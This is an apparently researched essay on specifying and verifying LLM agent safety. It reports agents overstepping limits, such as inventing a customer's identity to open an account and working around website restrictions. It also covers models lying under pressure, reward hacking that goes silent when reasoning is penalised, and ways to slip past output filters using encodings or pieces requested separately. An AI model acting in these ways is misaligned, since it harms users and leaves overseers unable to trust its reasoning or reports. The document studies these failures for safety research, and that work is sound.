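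An agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing, so *Toward Safe LLM Agents* judges enforcement by the *safe success rate*, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without a violation. Two of the survey's main figures seem to conflict. One monitor cut unsafe actions by 65.37%, but in another study, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. The survey gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, and the original papers show how much these two figures depend on their settings.

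Wang and Wei also tested *ProbGuard* on a simulated household agent. Their rule, written in a branching-time logic, requires that no possible future reach an unsafe state, such as the stove being on while the agent has been out of the kitchen for too long. From 30 recorded runs of each task, the monitor estimates how likely the agent is to move from one state to another. When the estimated chance of staying safe drops below 90%, it prompts the agent to reconsider. This lowered the unsafe rate from 40.63% to 14.07%, a relative reduction of 65.37%, but task completion also fell, from 59.38% to 47.74%. Stopping the agent instead lowered the unsafe rate to 2.60% and task completion to 10.42%.

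Without the monitor, the unsafe and completed shares add up to 100%, which suggests that every run counted as one or the other. If so, about 38% of the runs with prompting were neither, and preventing an accident often left the task unfinished. The monitor's estimates also have no formal guarantee, since Wang and Wei calculate that a guarantee would require at least 185 runs.

The 94% comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, and applies to one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the shop tasks of τ-bench. The verifier in this study is not a temporal-logic monitor. It is the same language model with the policy in its prompt, and after three rejections in a turn the last proposal goes through anyway. The safe success rates were:

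| Model | Tasks | Safe success without verifier | Safe success with verifier | All successes with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | Shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 5.5% |

The rate of safe success was already close to zero without the verifier, and adding the verifier raised it slightly or left it unchanged. These results are therefore not evidence that blocking unsafe actions prevents agents from succeeding safely. The clearest drawback was extra computation, since agents with the verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without it.

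Most violations involved invented identifiers. In one conversation the customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted these details and gave the agent access to an account. Sah and colleagues found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations. That rate is hard to reconcile with a verifier that intercepts 94% of forbidden actions, unless the two figures count different things.

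Agent-C reached 42% utility on the same shop tasks with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model than GPT-OSS-20B. The two studies audit violations differently, so the gap is not a clean comparison of the methods. Agent-C's result does show that an agent can finish tasks under strict enforcement. An agent's behaviour after a refusal matters a great deal, and not only in simulations. Anthropic reported in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites.

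Sah and colleagues propose to stop the inventions with a program that rejects any identifier the agent did not get from an earlier tool call. In first-order temporal logic this is one line:

for every identifier i, G (use(i) → O retrieved(i)).

Both propositions can be checked in a log, unlike `deceive`. The rule would have stopped the lookup of John Doe, but it would also block a lookup that used a real name and postcode the customer had just typed, unless `retrieved` also covers the user's messages.

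## What would a specification of honesty have to say?

A monitor cannot label a step of a trace `deceive` until somebody has decided what the word covers. People who ask for an honest chatbot may want its statements to be true, or want it to say what it believes, or want it not to mislead anyone. As candidate specifications for a model M, these become:

- *Truthfulness*: for every prompt x, every statement in M(x) is true.
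- *Honesty*: for every prompt x, M believes every statement in M(x).
- *Non-deception*: for every prompt x, M(x) does not intentionally cause anyone to hold a false belief that M does not share.

Suppose a shop has forty pairs of a shoe in stock and a customer asks five different sales assistants how many are left.

| The assistant believes | and answers | Truthful | Honest | Deceives the customer |
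|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | "Forty" | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | "Two" | no | yes | no |
| 40 | "Two", to hurry the customer | no | no | yes |
| 2 | "Forty", to make the shop look well stocked | yes | no | no |
| 40 | "We sold thirty pairs yesterday", to suggest that few are left | yes | yes | yes |

The last answer is true (thirty pairs did sell yesterday) and the assistant believes it, but it still gives the customer the wrong idea. Proving one of the three properties therefore doesn't prove the others.

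All three do better than refusal on the first part of the test for a usable specification. Their input set is every prompt up to some length, so nobody has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Exempting fiction, though, would bring back the sincerity problem of the chatbot that has to admit to being an AI. The output condition is the difficult part, because truth, belief and deception all depend on something outside the text.

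### Truth relative to a record

Whether "two pairs left" is true depends on the stockroom, so a machine cannot check the truthfulness condition from the response alone. A specification writer could add the state of the world as a second input and require the answer to be true in every possible state. Only an assistant that looks up the stock first, or avoids the subject, could satisfy this requirement.

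Professional fact-checkers have no formal definition of a correct verdict either, according to *SoK*. One organisation uses a six-point scale and another uses a five-point scale ending in "uncheckable", with no agreed way to convert between them. Fact-checkers must also make a claim precise before they can check it. "Unemployment is falling" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the country, the period, the measure and which revision of the data to use. None of the 121 works that the survey classified formally specifies this step, and none specifies how to correct a published verdict when the evidence changes.

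Fact-checkers manage by following a procedure. They compare a claim with sources they accept, and four of the five commitments in their international code of principles concern how they work, such as being open about sources. The survey points out that such a code has the structure of a specification. An agent's developer can do something similar by replacing "true" with "supported by a named record":

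for every product p and number n, G (states(p, n) → O[0, 1 min] stock_lookup(p, n)).

Here `stock_lookup(p, n)` holds when the shop's database has just returned n. If the assistant states quantities through a structured field, a program can evaluate both propositions. The same pattern covers an agent's claims about what it has done, since "I have run the tests" can be checked against the log. This is a useful part of truthfulness, but it only covers claims that can be compared with records. If the database is wrong, the assistant must give a false answer to satisfy the rule. As with refusal, the developer also needs a second requirement, in this case that customers get an answer.

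### Deception in a small war game

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) formally defines deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition and implements it as a program. The definition uses *structural causal games*, diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what. Each agent has a *policy*, a rule for choosing its action from what it observes. Once the chance events have happened, the policies determine everything else.

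Three definitions build on one another:

- An agent *believes* a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.
- An agent *intentionally causes* an outcome if the outcome is its reason for preferring its policy to some alternative. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, it would be content with the alternative.
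- S *deceives* T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes φ, φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

These definitions refer only to conduct, which makes them attractive for a verifier.

In their example, an army S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. S knows which, but its opponent T does not. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak army or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. S scores 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

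| S is | S chooses to | Score if T attacks only when S retreats | Score if T never attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | defend | 3 | 3 |
| strong | retreat | 0 | 2 |
| weak | defend | 2 | 2 |
| weak | retreat | 1 | 3 |

If T attacks only when S retreats, S does best by defending, whatever its type. T knows that nine armies in ten are strong, so it does best not to attack when S defends. Neither can gain by changing only its own policy.

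When S is weak, it defends and T holds back. T would also have held back had it observed that S was strong, and would have attacked had it observed that S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. The test for intention compares S's policy with the honest one of defending when strong and retreating when weak. If T were certain never to attack, a weak S would rather retreat, for a score of 3 instead of 2, so S defends *in order to* prevent the attack. Finally, S does not believe that it is strong, since it would not have acted differently had it observed that it was weak. (The paper says here that S does not believe it is weak, but the definition needs "strong".) All the conditions hold, so S deceives T. S's average score is 2.9, only slightly more than the 2.8 it would get from the honest policy.

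By the same definition, S does not believe that it is *weak* either, because it defends in both cases. An agent can therefore deceive without believing the opposite of what it conveys. That seems right for a sales assistant that says whatever closes the sale and doesn't track the stock. The honesty condition is harder to apply to such an assistant, because it has no belief to compare with its statement.

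Sahbane and colleagues check a policy by going through every possible outcome of the chance events and testing the conditions in each. Because the check is exhaustive, it is sound and complete. They use it as a *shield* during training, so a better-scoring policy replaces the current one only if it passes. With the shield, the agent learned the best non-deceptive policy in both of their games. They also tried training S as if its action had no effect on T, which removed deception from the war game too. In the other game, S earns points only by influencing T's guess about a number, usually by helping T get it right. The agent learned nothing there, because excluding all influence rules out teaching as well as deceiving.

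To apply the definition to the shoe shop, a verifier would have to observe:

1. how many pairs are really in stock
2. what the customer would do on learning that there were forty pairs, and on learning that there were two
3. what the assistant would say if the customer were certain to buy anyway
4. which honest policy to use for comparison.

The developer can approximate the third item by running the assistant again with a changed context, but nobody can make the customer decide again under changed conditions. An experiment on thousands of customers would give an average effect, while the definition depends on whether this particular customer would have acted differently.

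So the definition comes close to what people mean by deception, and a machine can evaluate it in a game with written rules. For a chatbot, though, the input set would have to contain people and their reactions. The definition also misses some lies. Under it, a customer who would buy the shoes regardless of the stock has no belief about the stock, so lying to that customer about it doesn't count as deception.

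### Asking without pressure

If honesty means saying what one believes, the verifier has to know what the model believes. The most direct way to find out is to ask the model when it has no reason to lie, then compare that answer with what it says when it has one. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) does this with 1,500 examples and keeps 500 of them private to detect models tuned to the test. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept it as true.

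Each example has a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A person wrote a *pressure prompt* that gives the model a reason to state something else. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds:

- well-known facts that the situation makes it convenient to deny
- facts that the model receives privately, along with encouragement to tell the user something different
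- questions about a falsehood that the model has already told
- requests for made-up statistics
- unfinished drafts that contain falsehoods
- requests for disinformation.

The model first answers the pressure prompt. In separate conversations, it answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times, and for yes-or-no propositions it also answers two indirect questions. If these answers disagree, the model counts as having "no belief". Privately supplied facts don't require these questions, because the prompt contains them. A judge model converts each answer into a value for the proposition, and an ordinary program compares the values. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, while a belief that contradicts the known answer counts only as inaccurate.

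The group tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or earlier. Of the ten whose lying rates the paper lists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0%. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. When models neither lied nor were explicitly honest, they dodged the question or had no consistent belief.

Some evidence suggests that the procedure detects what it is meant to. The group labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, in effect, whether it had told the truth, using a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. Both figures would be low for an oracle in a certificate.

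Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as 1 minus the share of lies, and neither evasions nor cases without a belief count as lies. A model that always changed the subject would therefore score 100%, as would one that never gave the same answer three times. This affects one of their main findings, that models trained with more computation were less honest (a rank correlation of −0.60) although they were more accurate (+0.87). The paper also reports that larger models give consistent answers more often, so small models have fewer beliefs to contradict, which could produce part of the negative correlation. Counting only the examples where a model has a belief, as the paper does in a separate analysis, would compare model sizes more fairly.

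As a specification, MASK provides a list of prompts, whereas a verifier would want a set. A developer could treat the prompts as draws from a distribution and compute a confidence interval, with the usual limits of such certificates. The meaning of the condition is more debatable. The benchmark covers false statements but not misleading omissions, so the assistant who mentions yesterday's thirty sales would pass. Intent is built into the prompts, and nobody checks the answers for it. In some examples, the model drafts text for a user who already knows the facts and wants to mislead a third party. It is reasonable to demand that the model refuse, but doing so is closer to refusing a harmful request than to being honest with the user.

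The central assumption is that a model's answer to a neutral prompt reflects its belief. The self-reports suggest this is often about right for the models tested. However, a model that told the same falsehood with and without visible pressure would count as honest.

### Reading the belief from activations

A *probe* avoids asking. It is a small classifier that takes a model's activations while the model processes a statement and estimates whether the model treats the statement as true. If the probe worked, the honesty condition would be computable:

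for every prompt x and every statement s in M(x), probe(h(s)) ≥ 0.5,

where h(s) stands for the activations at that statement.

There is some reason to expect beliefs to leave traces inside a model. Ren and colleagues cite work on a network trained on the board game Othello, which keeps an internal representation of the board. They also took the difference between a model's activations under honest and dishonest instructions and trained the model to shift its activations in the honest direction. This raised the honesty score by 6.6% for Llama-2-7B and 13.1% for Llama-2-13B. Adding an instruction to be truthful raised it by 12.2% and 8.8%, so the intervention had no clear advantage. The result does show that the direction is related to lying, but the direction separates a model told to be honest from one told to be dishonest, and a model that lies without being told to may have different activations.

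The deeper problem is the labels. To train a probe, people have to label statements as true or false, and they can label only what they know. The probe may learn to detect either what the model believes or what a well-informed person would say, because the two coincide on every training example.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera, but a thief might tamper with the picture. The developers train a "reporter", which reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

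| Situation | Camera picture | Reporter that passes on what the system knows | Reporter that predicts what a person would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Clumsy theft | empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| Theft with a tampered camera | diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Training data can contain only cases that people label correctly, such as those in the first two rows. Both reporters answer these perfectly, so the developers cannot tell from accuracy on them which reporter they have. The reporters differ in the last row, which is the case the developers wanted a reporter for.

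One response is to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from a property that truth must have: a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. For each question they form a pair, one version answered "yes" and the other "no", and look for a probe whose outputs p and p′ on the two versions make

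(p − (1 − p′))² + min(p, p′)²

as small as possible. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything.

Truth satisfies this condition, but so do many other properties, such as "the customer would agree with this" and "this is what the company's brochure claims", which also flip when the answer flips. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the condition. In their experiments, probes of this kind sometimes found a different prominent feature, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt. The condition is exact and a machine can evaluate it, but it doesn't distinguish the model's belief from other features that behave like a truth value.

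### The same answer whatever the incentive

Another approach dispenses with belief altogether. An honest assistant's answer about the stock shouldn't depend on whether it earns a commission. So the specification can require:

for every question q and all contexts c and c′ that differ only in incentive, answer(M, c, q) = answer(M, c′, q).

This is a hyperproperty, because it takes two runs to violate it. Checking it doesn't require knowing the true answer or what the model believes, and a counterexample is a pair of transcripts that anyone can read. For questions with short answers, such as a number or a yes or no, a program can compare the answers exactly. It can also generate pairs of contexts by adding or removing a sentence about commission.

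A specification must define "differ only in incentive" carefully, because incentives often carry information. "The manager wants these gone by tonight" gives the assistant a reason to invent a shortage, but it also suggests that plenty are left, so an honest assistant without access to the stock list might change its estimate. For this reason, Ren and colleagues exclude prompts containing claims of new evidence.

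Even with perfect pairs of contexts, a consistent liar passes. Let b(q) be the answer that the model believes to a yes-or-no question q, and suppose that it always gives the opposite:

answer(M, c, q) = not b(q), for every context c.

The right-hand side doesn't contain c, so the answer is the same in every context and the specification holds for every question. MASK would also fail to detect the dishonesty. It would record the model's neutral answer, "not b(q)", as the model's belief, and the answer under pressure would match it, so the model would appear honest but poorly informed.

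Comparing answers in a more sophisticated way cannot fix this. Of the two assistants who answer "two", one is mistaken and the other is lying. If the liar answers every question in every context exactly as the mistaken assistant does, both will pass or both will fail any specification that refers only to texts, even one that compares a thousand runs.

In practice, a lying model has to keep much of its other behaviour consistent with the lie to be indistinguishable from a mistaken one. People who know the truth can notice that a model which is right about everything else is strangely wrong about stock levels. An agent's actions are also evidence. If it tells customers that two pairs are left but doesn't order any more, its orders fit a belief that forty are left. The definition from causal games would use this evidence, because it identifies belief with conduct. But if the agent also orders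 as though only two were left, it counts as mistaken under that definition, whatever its activations suggest. Anyone who still wants to call it a liar needs a better account of belief than conduct provides, and so far probes have not supplied one.

Training on the consistency condition might not make an assistant honest. An assistant that lies only when it earns a commission can become consistent by telling the truth in both contexts or by lying in both. If nobody checks the stock, the training signal is the same for either.

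### When the reasoning is the evidence

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this chain may show what the model believes. If it reads "there are forty pairs, but I'll say two", no probe is needed to find the belief. A specification could require the answer to follow from the chain, and a monitor could check the chain for bad intentions. Both depend on how well the chain reflects what the model then does.

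*BEAVER* measured this for two reasoning models. It sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task, across two tasks, and used its verifier to bound the probability of an unacceptable answer given each chain. An answer counts as risky if that probability is provably above 10%. A chain counts as safe if it contains a decision to refuse a toxic request or, for programming, a code draft that passes the security rules.

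| Model | Task | Safe chains | Followed by a provably risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Secure code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Secure code | 164 | 80 (49%) |

The toxicity figures are lower limits, because refusals are hard to certify. The verifier left 52 of the 103 answers in the first row undecided, and 291 of the 301 in the second. The figures are therefore less reassuring than they look next to the chains without a decision to refuse, 58% and 51% of which led to provably risky answers.

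In the programming cases that the team inspected, the code drafted in the chain of thought ended before the dangerous line, and the model added that line only in its answer. So the programming figures, alarming as they look, don't show a model planning one thing and doing another, though a monitor that approved the chain of thought would have approved code it hadn't seen.

In these experiments nobody was training the models to make their reasoning look good. Google has described what can happen when training does put pressure on the text. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain. The shortcuts are known as *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended,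 for example by writing code that recognises the tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Over the course of training:

- words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more frequent
- the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

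The 61% is not a fall in the number of openly mentioned hacks. The conduct got worse, but the vocabulary changed much more. For example, 1,000 hacks at the start would include 112 silent ones and 888 mentioned ones. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as their typical features, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silent and 801 mentioned. Silent hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only a tenth.

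In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop, although the comparison involves only two runs. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Written as a specification, the penalty amounts to "the reasoning never mentions a shortcut". A machine can go through chains of thought and check each one against a list of words, so the specification passes the first two parts of the test. But a model can meet it either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Judged by the words alone, this run was steadily improving. The same problem would apply to a rule such as "the reasoning never expresses an intention to deceive". The more effectively a developer trained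 a model to follow that rule, the less its compliance would show about whether it intended to deceive.

A model's reasoning can become misleading even when nobody targets it in training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training with a *KL penalty*, a common technique that discourages a model from writing text its earlier version would have been unlikely to produce. The models learned to hack while their reasoning described actually solving the problem. A plausible explanation is that the earlier version would rarely have written about cheating, so the penalty would have discouraged candid reasoning.

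Checking whether the answer follows from the chain could catch this kind of case, because the chain describes a solution while the code contains a trick. If the chain doesn't mention the trick but doesn't contradict the code either, someone has to examine the solution itself. That is feasible for reward hacking, because the trick is in the code, but a lie about what the model believes leaves no comparable artifact to examine.

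## Do impossibility results rule out specifications of meaning?

Some researchers cite theorems to argue that nobody can fully specify what makes an AI system's behaviour harmful. Most of these theorems are correct, but they prove different things, and each rests on assumptions that a real chatbot or agent may not meet.

### Rice's theorem and one fixed model

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns *semantic* properties of programs, which depend only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how its code is written. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has it.

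Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints "boo". For any program P, we could write a new one that runs P, discards its output and then prints "boo". The new program prints "boo" if and only if P stops, so the checker would tell us whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as Turing's proof for the factorial program, or checkers that sometimes return "don't know".

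A deployed language model is a particular program, and a length limit guarantees that it stops. If the software always picks the most likely token, then whether the model meets a precise requirement on all twenty-token prompts is decidable, because one could in principle run the model on each prompt and check the result. But there are about 10^94 such prompts, so a computer that handles 10^18 of them per second would take about 3 × 10^68 years.

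Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, apply Rice's theorem to filters that judge programs written by a chatbot, for instance to detect malware. They acknowledge that the theorem "does not technically apply" to computers with limited memory and inputs of limited length, but point out that malware detection is hard in practice too. An agent platform could run only programs that come with a proof of safety, but it would then reject harmless programs that lack one.

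"Semantic" also has a narrower meaning in Rice's theorem than in everyday speech. The theorem applies to properties that are already exactly defined, such as printing "boo", so it does not show whether anyone can define harm.

### What verification costs

For ReLU networks, Bollig proves that deciding whether an input violates a linear specification is NP-complete. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each switch in the puzzle is on (1) or off (0), and each clue lists three settings, at least one of which must be right. The clue "a is on, b is on or c is on" becomes

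1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three switches are off and 1 otherwise. For a clue that wants b off, 1 − b replaces b. The network adds up the clues, so the total equals the number of clues exactly when the puzzle is solved. Another small piece, max(0, a − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − a) − 0.5, is zero only when a is 0 or 1, which lets the specification rule out half-pressed switches. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm is.

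Proving that *no* input violates the specification is coNP-complete. A counterexample is short, but a proof that none exists may have to be extremely long. This is the worst case, and useful networks can be much easier to verify, as the aircraft-collision networks were for the best tools in 2026.

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. Bollig proves that no algorithm can tell, for every such network, whether it accepts at least one sequence. The proof relies on sequences of unlimited length and a state that stores numbers with unlimited precision. If each number in the state can only be 0 or 1, the network has finitely many states and an algorithm can answer the question.

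Length and precision matter for transformers too. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a transformer that classifies texts accepts at least one text. Many verification tasks include this problem, because a counterexample is a text that produces a forbidden answer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each attention step uses a single position instead of blending several.

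| Transformer | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|
| Unlimited text length, precision that grows with length | Undecidable |
| Limited text length | Decidable, but NP-complete or harder |
| Unlimited text length, fixed number of bits per value | Decidable, but provably not in polynomial time |
| Unlimited text length, one position per attention step | Decidable, but can need exponential memory |

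Bergsträßer and colleagues prove the last result by building small transformers that count to extremely large numbers. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with a parameter n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which is more than 10^308 for n = 10. A tester would never find such a text, but no deployed model could process it either, so a realistic length limit removes these particular counterexamples.

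Sälzer and colleagues also stress that undecidability rules out only methods that are automatic, sound and complete all at once.

Even for an undecidable class of problems, a tool may settle the cases people care about. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) learn and verify programs in C-RASP, a small language based on counting that captures much of what transformers can compute. For example, a C-RASP program recognises balanced brackets by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end. No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts any input. Yet when Jiang and colleagues translated their benchmark programs into a language with mature verification tools, learning and verifying each one took at most 300 seconds in total. This is encouraging about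 the computational difficulty of verification, but the benchmarks are toy tasks with exact definitions, so the result doesn't help with defining harm.

### Filtering text by its meaning

Because Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, Glukhov and colleagues prove a second result that allows for limited text lengths. It concerns a filter that sees only a chatbot's output and has to block forbidden content. They make three assumptions:

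1. The chatbot can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
2. The user may know how to decode the result, and the filter doesn't know which code the user has in mind.
3. If a text is forbidden, so is any coded version of it that the user can decode.

For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The permitted text might be an encoded version of the forbidden one, so the filter has to block it. A filter that meets the third requirement must therefore block everything or nothing.

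The proof is less worrying than it sounds because it allows any code. If a code is a table that pairs "Lovely weather today" with a forbidden document, a user who holds the table already has the document. A code is useful to an attacker only if it follows a short rule that works on texts the attacker hasn't seen. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers often don't know which outputs a filter permits and would need such a general-purpose rule. Ordinary encryption produces gibberish, which a filter can block, but other methods can hide messages in normal-looking text.

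The filter could also look for the code in the conversation, since the chatbot has to learn it from somewhere. Glukhov and colleagues reply that a request can contain a program whose effect is clear only when it runs. But if the program has a time limit, the filter can run it, so the problem is again how much computation the filter needs.

To specify refusal, an output condition on the response alone is too weak, because what a reader learns from a text depends on what they already know. The condition should cover at least the whole conversation, and even then it will miss codes agreed on outside it.

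Their other argument doesn't need codes. A user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. For example, one answer might give an unnamed patient's home town and another the patient's age and occupation. Neither identifies the patient, but together they might. A proof that every single response is harmless would not cover the combination:

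harmless(r₁) and harmless(r₂) does not imply harmless(r₁ and r₂ together).

Harm of this kind is a hyperproperty of several conversations. A specification could refer to everything one user has received, but the provider would have to know which accounts belong to the same person. The specification also couldn't cover pieces the user got from a library.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat filtering as a security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring. They also describe a much stricter option, in which the system may give only answers from a pre-approved list. This makes the outputs easy to check but severely limits what the system can do. It suits narrow tasks, such as giving the fixed reply that Casadio and colleagues proposed for users who ask whether they are talking to a machine.

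### Is every specification of harm incomplete?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible in principle. Let O be the true division of situations into harmful and harmless, and let S be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how much there is to learn about O. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of this the specification supplies. Young's theorem is

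I(O; S) < H(O).

By a standard result, the left side never exceeds the right, and the two are equal when S fully determines O. Young adds the claim that they are never equal. According to the proof sketch, harm is external to the specification, so O contains information that S lacks. A perfect specification would lack nothing, which contradicts this.

But the first step assumes the conclusion if "external" means that the specification lacks some of the information. If "external" means only that something outside the specification settles what counts as harmful, the theorem is false. Suppose a regulator rules on whether each of three products is harmful, and each ruling could equally well have gone either way. H(O) is then 3 bits. A specification that copies two of the rulings supplies 2 bits, and one that copies all three supplies all 3. The second specification is complete even though the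 regulator is outside it.

Young compares a specification to a map, which cannot contain everything about the territory. Harm may well be more like a territory than like three rulings, since chemotherapy can harm one patient and benefit another, and people may recognise new kinds of harm after a specification is finished. These are good reasons to expect gaps in a specification, but they come from observing how people use the word "harm", and the inequality does not strengthen them.

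Another part of the argument concerns disagreement about meaning. Young defines the *semantic entropy* of a concept as

−Σ P(m) · log₂ P(m), summing over its possible meanings m,

where P(m) is the weight that people give to meaning m. If half of them take "harm" to mean physical injury, a quarter emotional distress and a quarter economic damage, the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with a concept whose semantic entropy is above zero. The supporting argument goes from "H(O) is above zero" to "the specification must fall short", but the regulator's rulings are a counterexample to that step. The disagreement itself is a real obstacle, though of another kind. While people mean different things by "harm", there is no single O for a specification to match.

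Young also proposes I(O; S) / H(O) as a measure of how well aligned a system is. This would be a poor safety measure. A specification that labelled every harmful action safe and every safe action harmful would score a perfect 1, because swapping the labels would recover the truth.

A useful specification can also have a low ratio. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 possible actions are harmful, and the specification forbids only five actions, all of them harmful. The ratio is about 0.40. But if a verifier proves that the agent never takes any of those five actions, the proof holds in full for them, so the specification is partial but sound for what it covers. The rule that an agent must not pay without a matching confirmation is of this kind, because it excludes one way of losing the user's money without defining financial harm in general.

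Young's argument does not rule out such specifications, and Young accepts that verification can reduce uncertainty about harm. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes verifiable safety limits that hardware enforces whatever state the software is in, and these limits are also partial specifications.

### Undecidable, expensive or undefined

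A computer of unlimited speed would remove some of these obstacles but not others. If text length were limited, it could answer any exactly stated question about a deployed model by trying every case. NP-completeness would then no longer be an obstacle, and neither would the result in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025). Under certain cryptographic assumptions, that paper constructs language models whose harmful prompts no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

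A proof that a problem cannot be decided efficiently is about its hardest cases. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) proves that checking a set of rules against the possible meanings of their terms is NP-complete, even with only two meanings per term. It concludes that a system which responds quickly to complex rules cannot have checked them completely. That doesn't follow, because a particular set of rules may be easy to check.

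"Cannot be decided" is a stronger claim. It means that no method works for all programs, or for all transformers with unlimited text length and precision, however fast the computer. Engineers can often avoid this problem by limiting lengths, restricting the programs an agent may run, or accepting a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown".

None of this helps when a requirement has no agreed definition. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) quotes the verdict that attempts to explain the nature of harm are "a mess", and notes that the European Union's proposed AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times. Exact definitions exist, but they conflict. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes causal definitions, under which a decision harms someone if it causes the harm, from counterfactual ones, under which it harms someone who would otherwise have been better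 off. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) suggests a definition that also compares the outcome with a "default utility", which somebody has to choose.

Suppose an agent wastes 100 dollars of a user's money, and another agent would have wasted the same 100 dollars a minute later. The first agent harmed the user under the causal definition of harm, but not under the counterfactual one, because the user would have lost the money anyway. A verifier with a model of both agents could apply either definition, but the two would give opposite verdicts on the same trace. People would still have to choose between the definitions, however much computing power the verifier had.

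## How can one tell whether a formal specification means what was intended?

After people agree on a definition, someone still has to write it down correctly, and a proof covers only what they wrote. Agent-C, for instance, perfectly enforces a refund formula that is looser than the shop's policy.

### How well do language models translate requests?

Most people who have requirements can't write formulas, so researchers increasingly have language models write them. The best measurements of this come from planning, where a program called a planner finds a series of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Many planners take their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Suppose a user wants block A on top of block B, but the model writes a PDDL file whose goal is B on top of A. The file is well formed, the planner finds a plan, and a validator confirms that the plan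 reaches the goal, even though it stacks the blocks in the wrong order.

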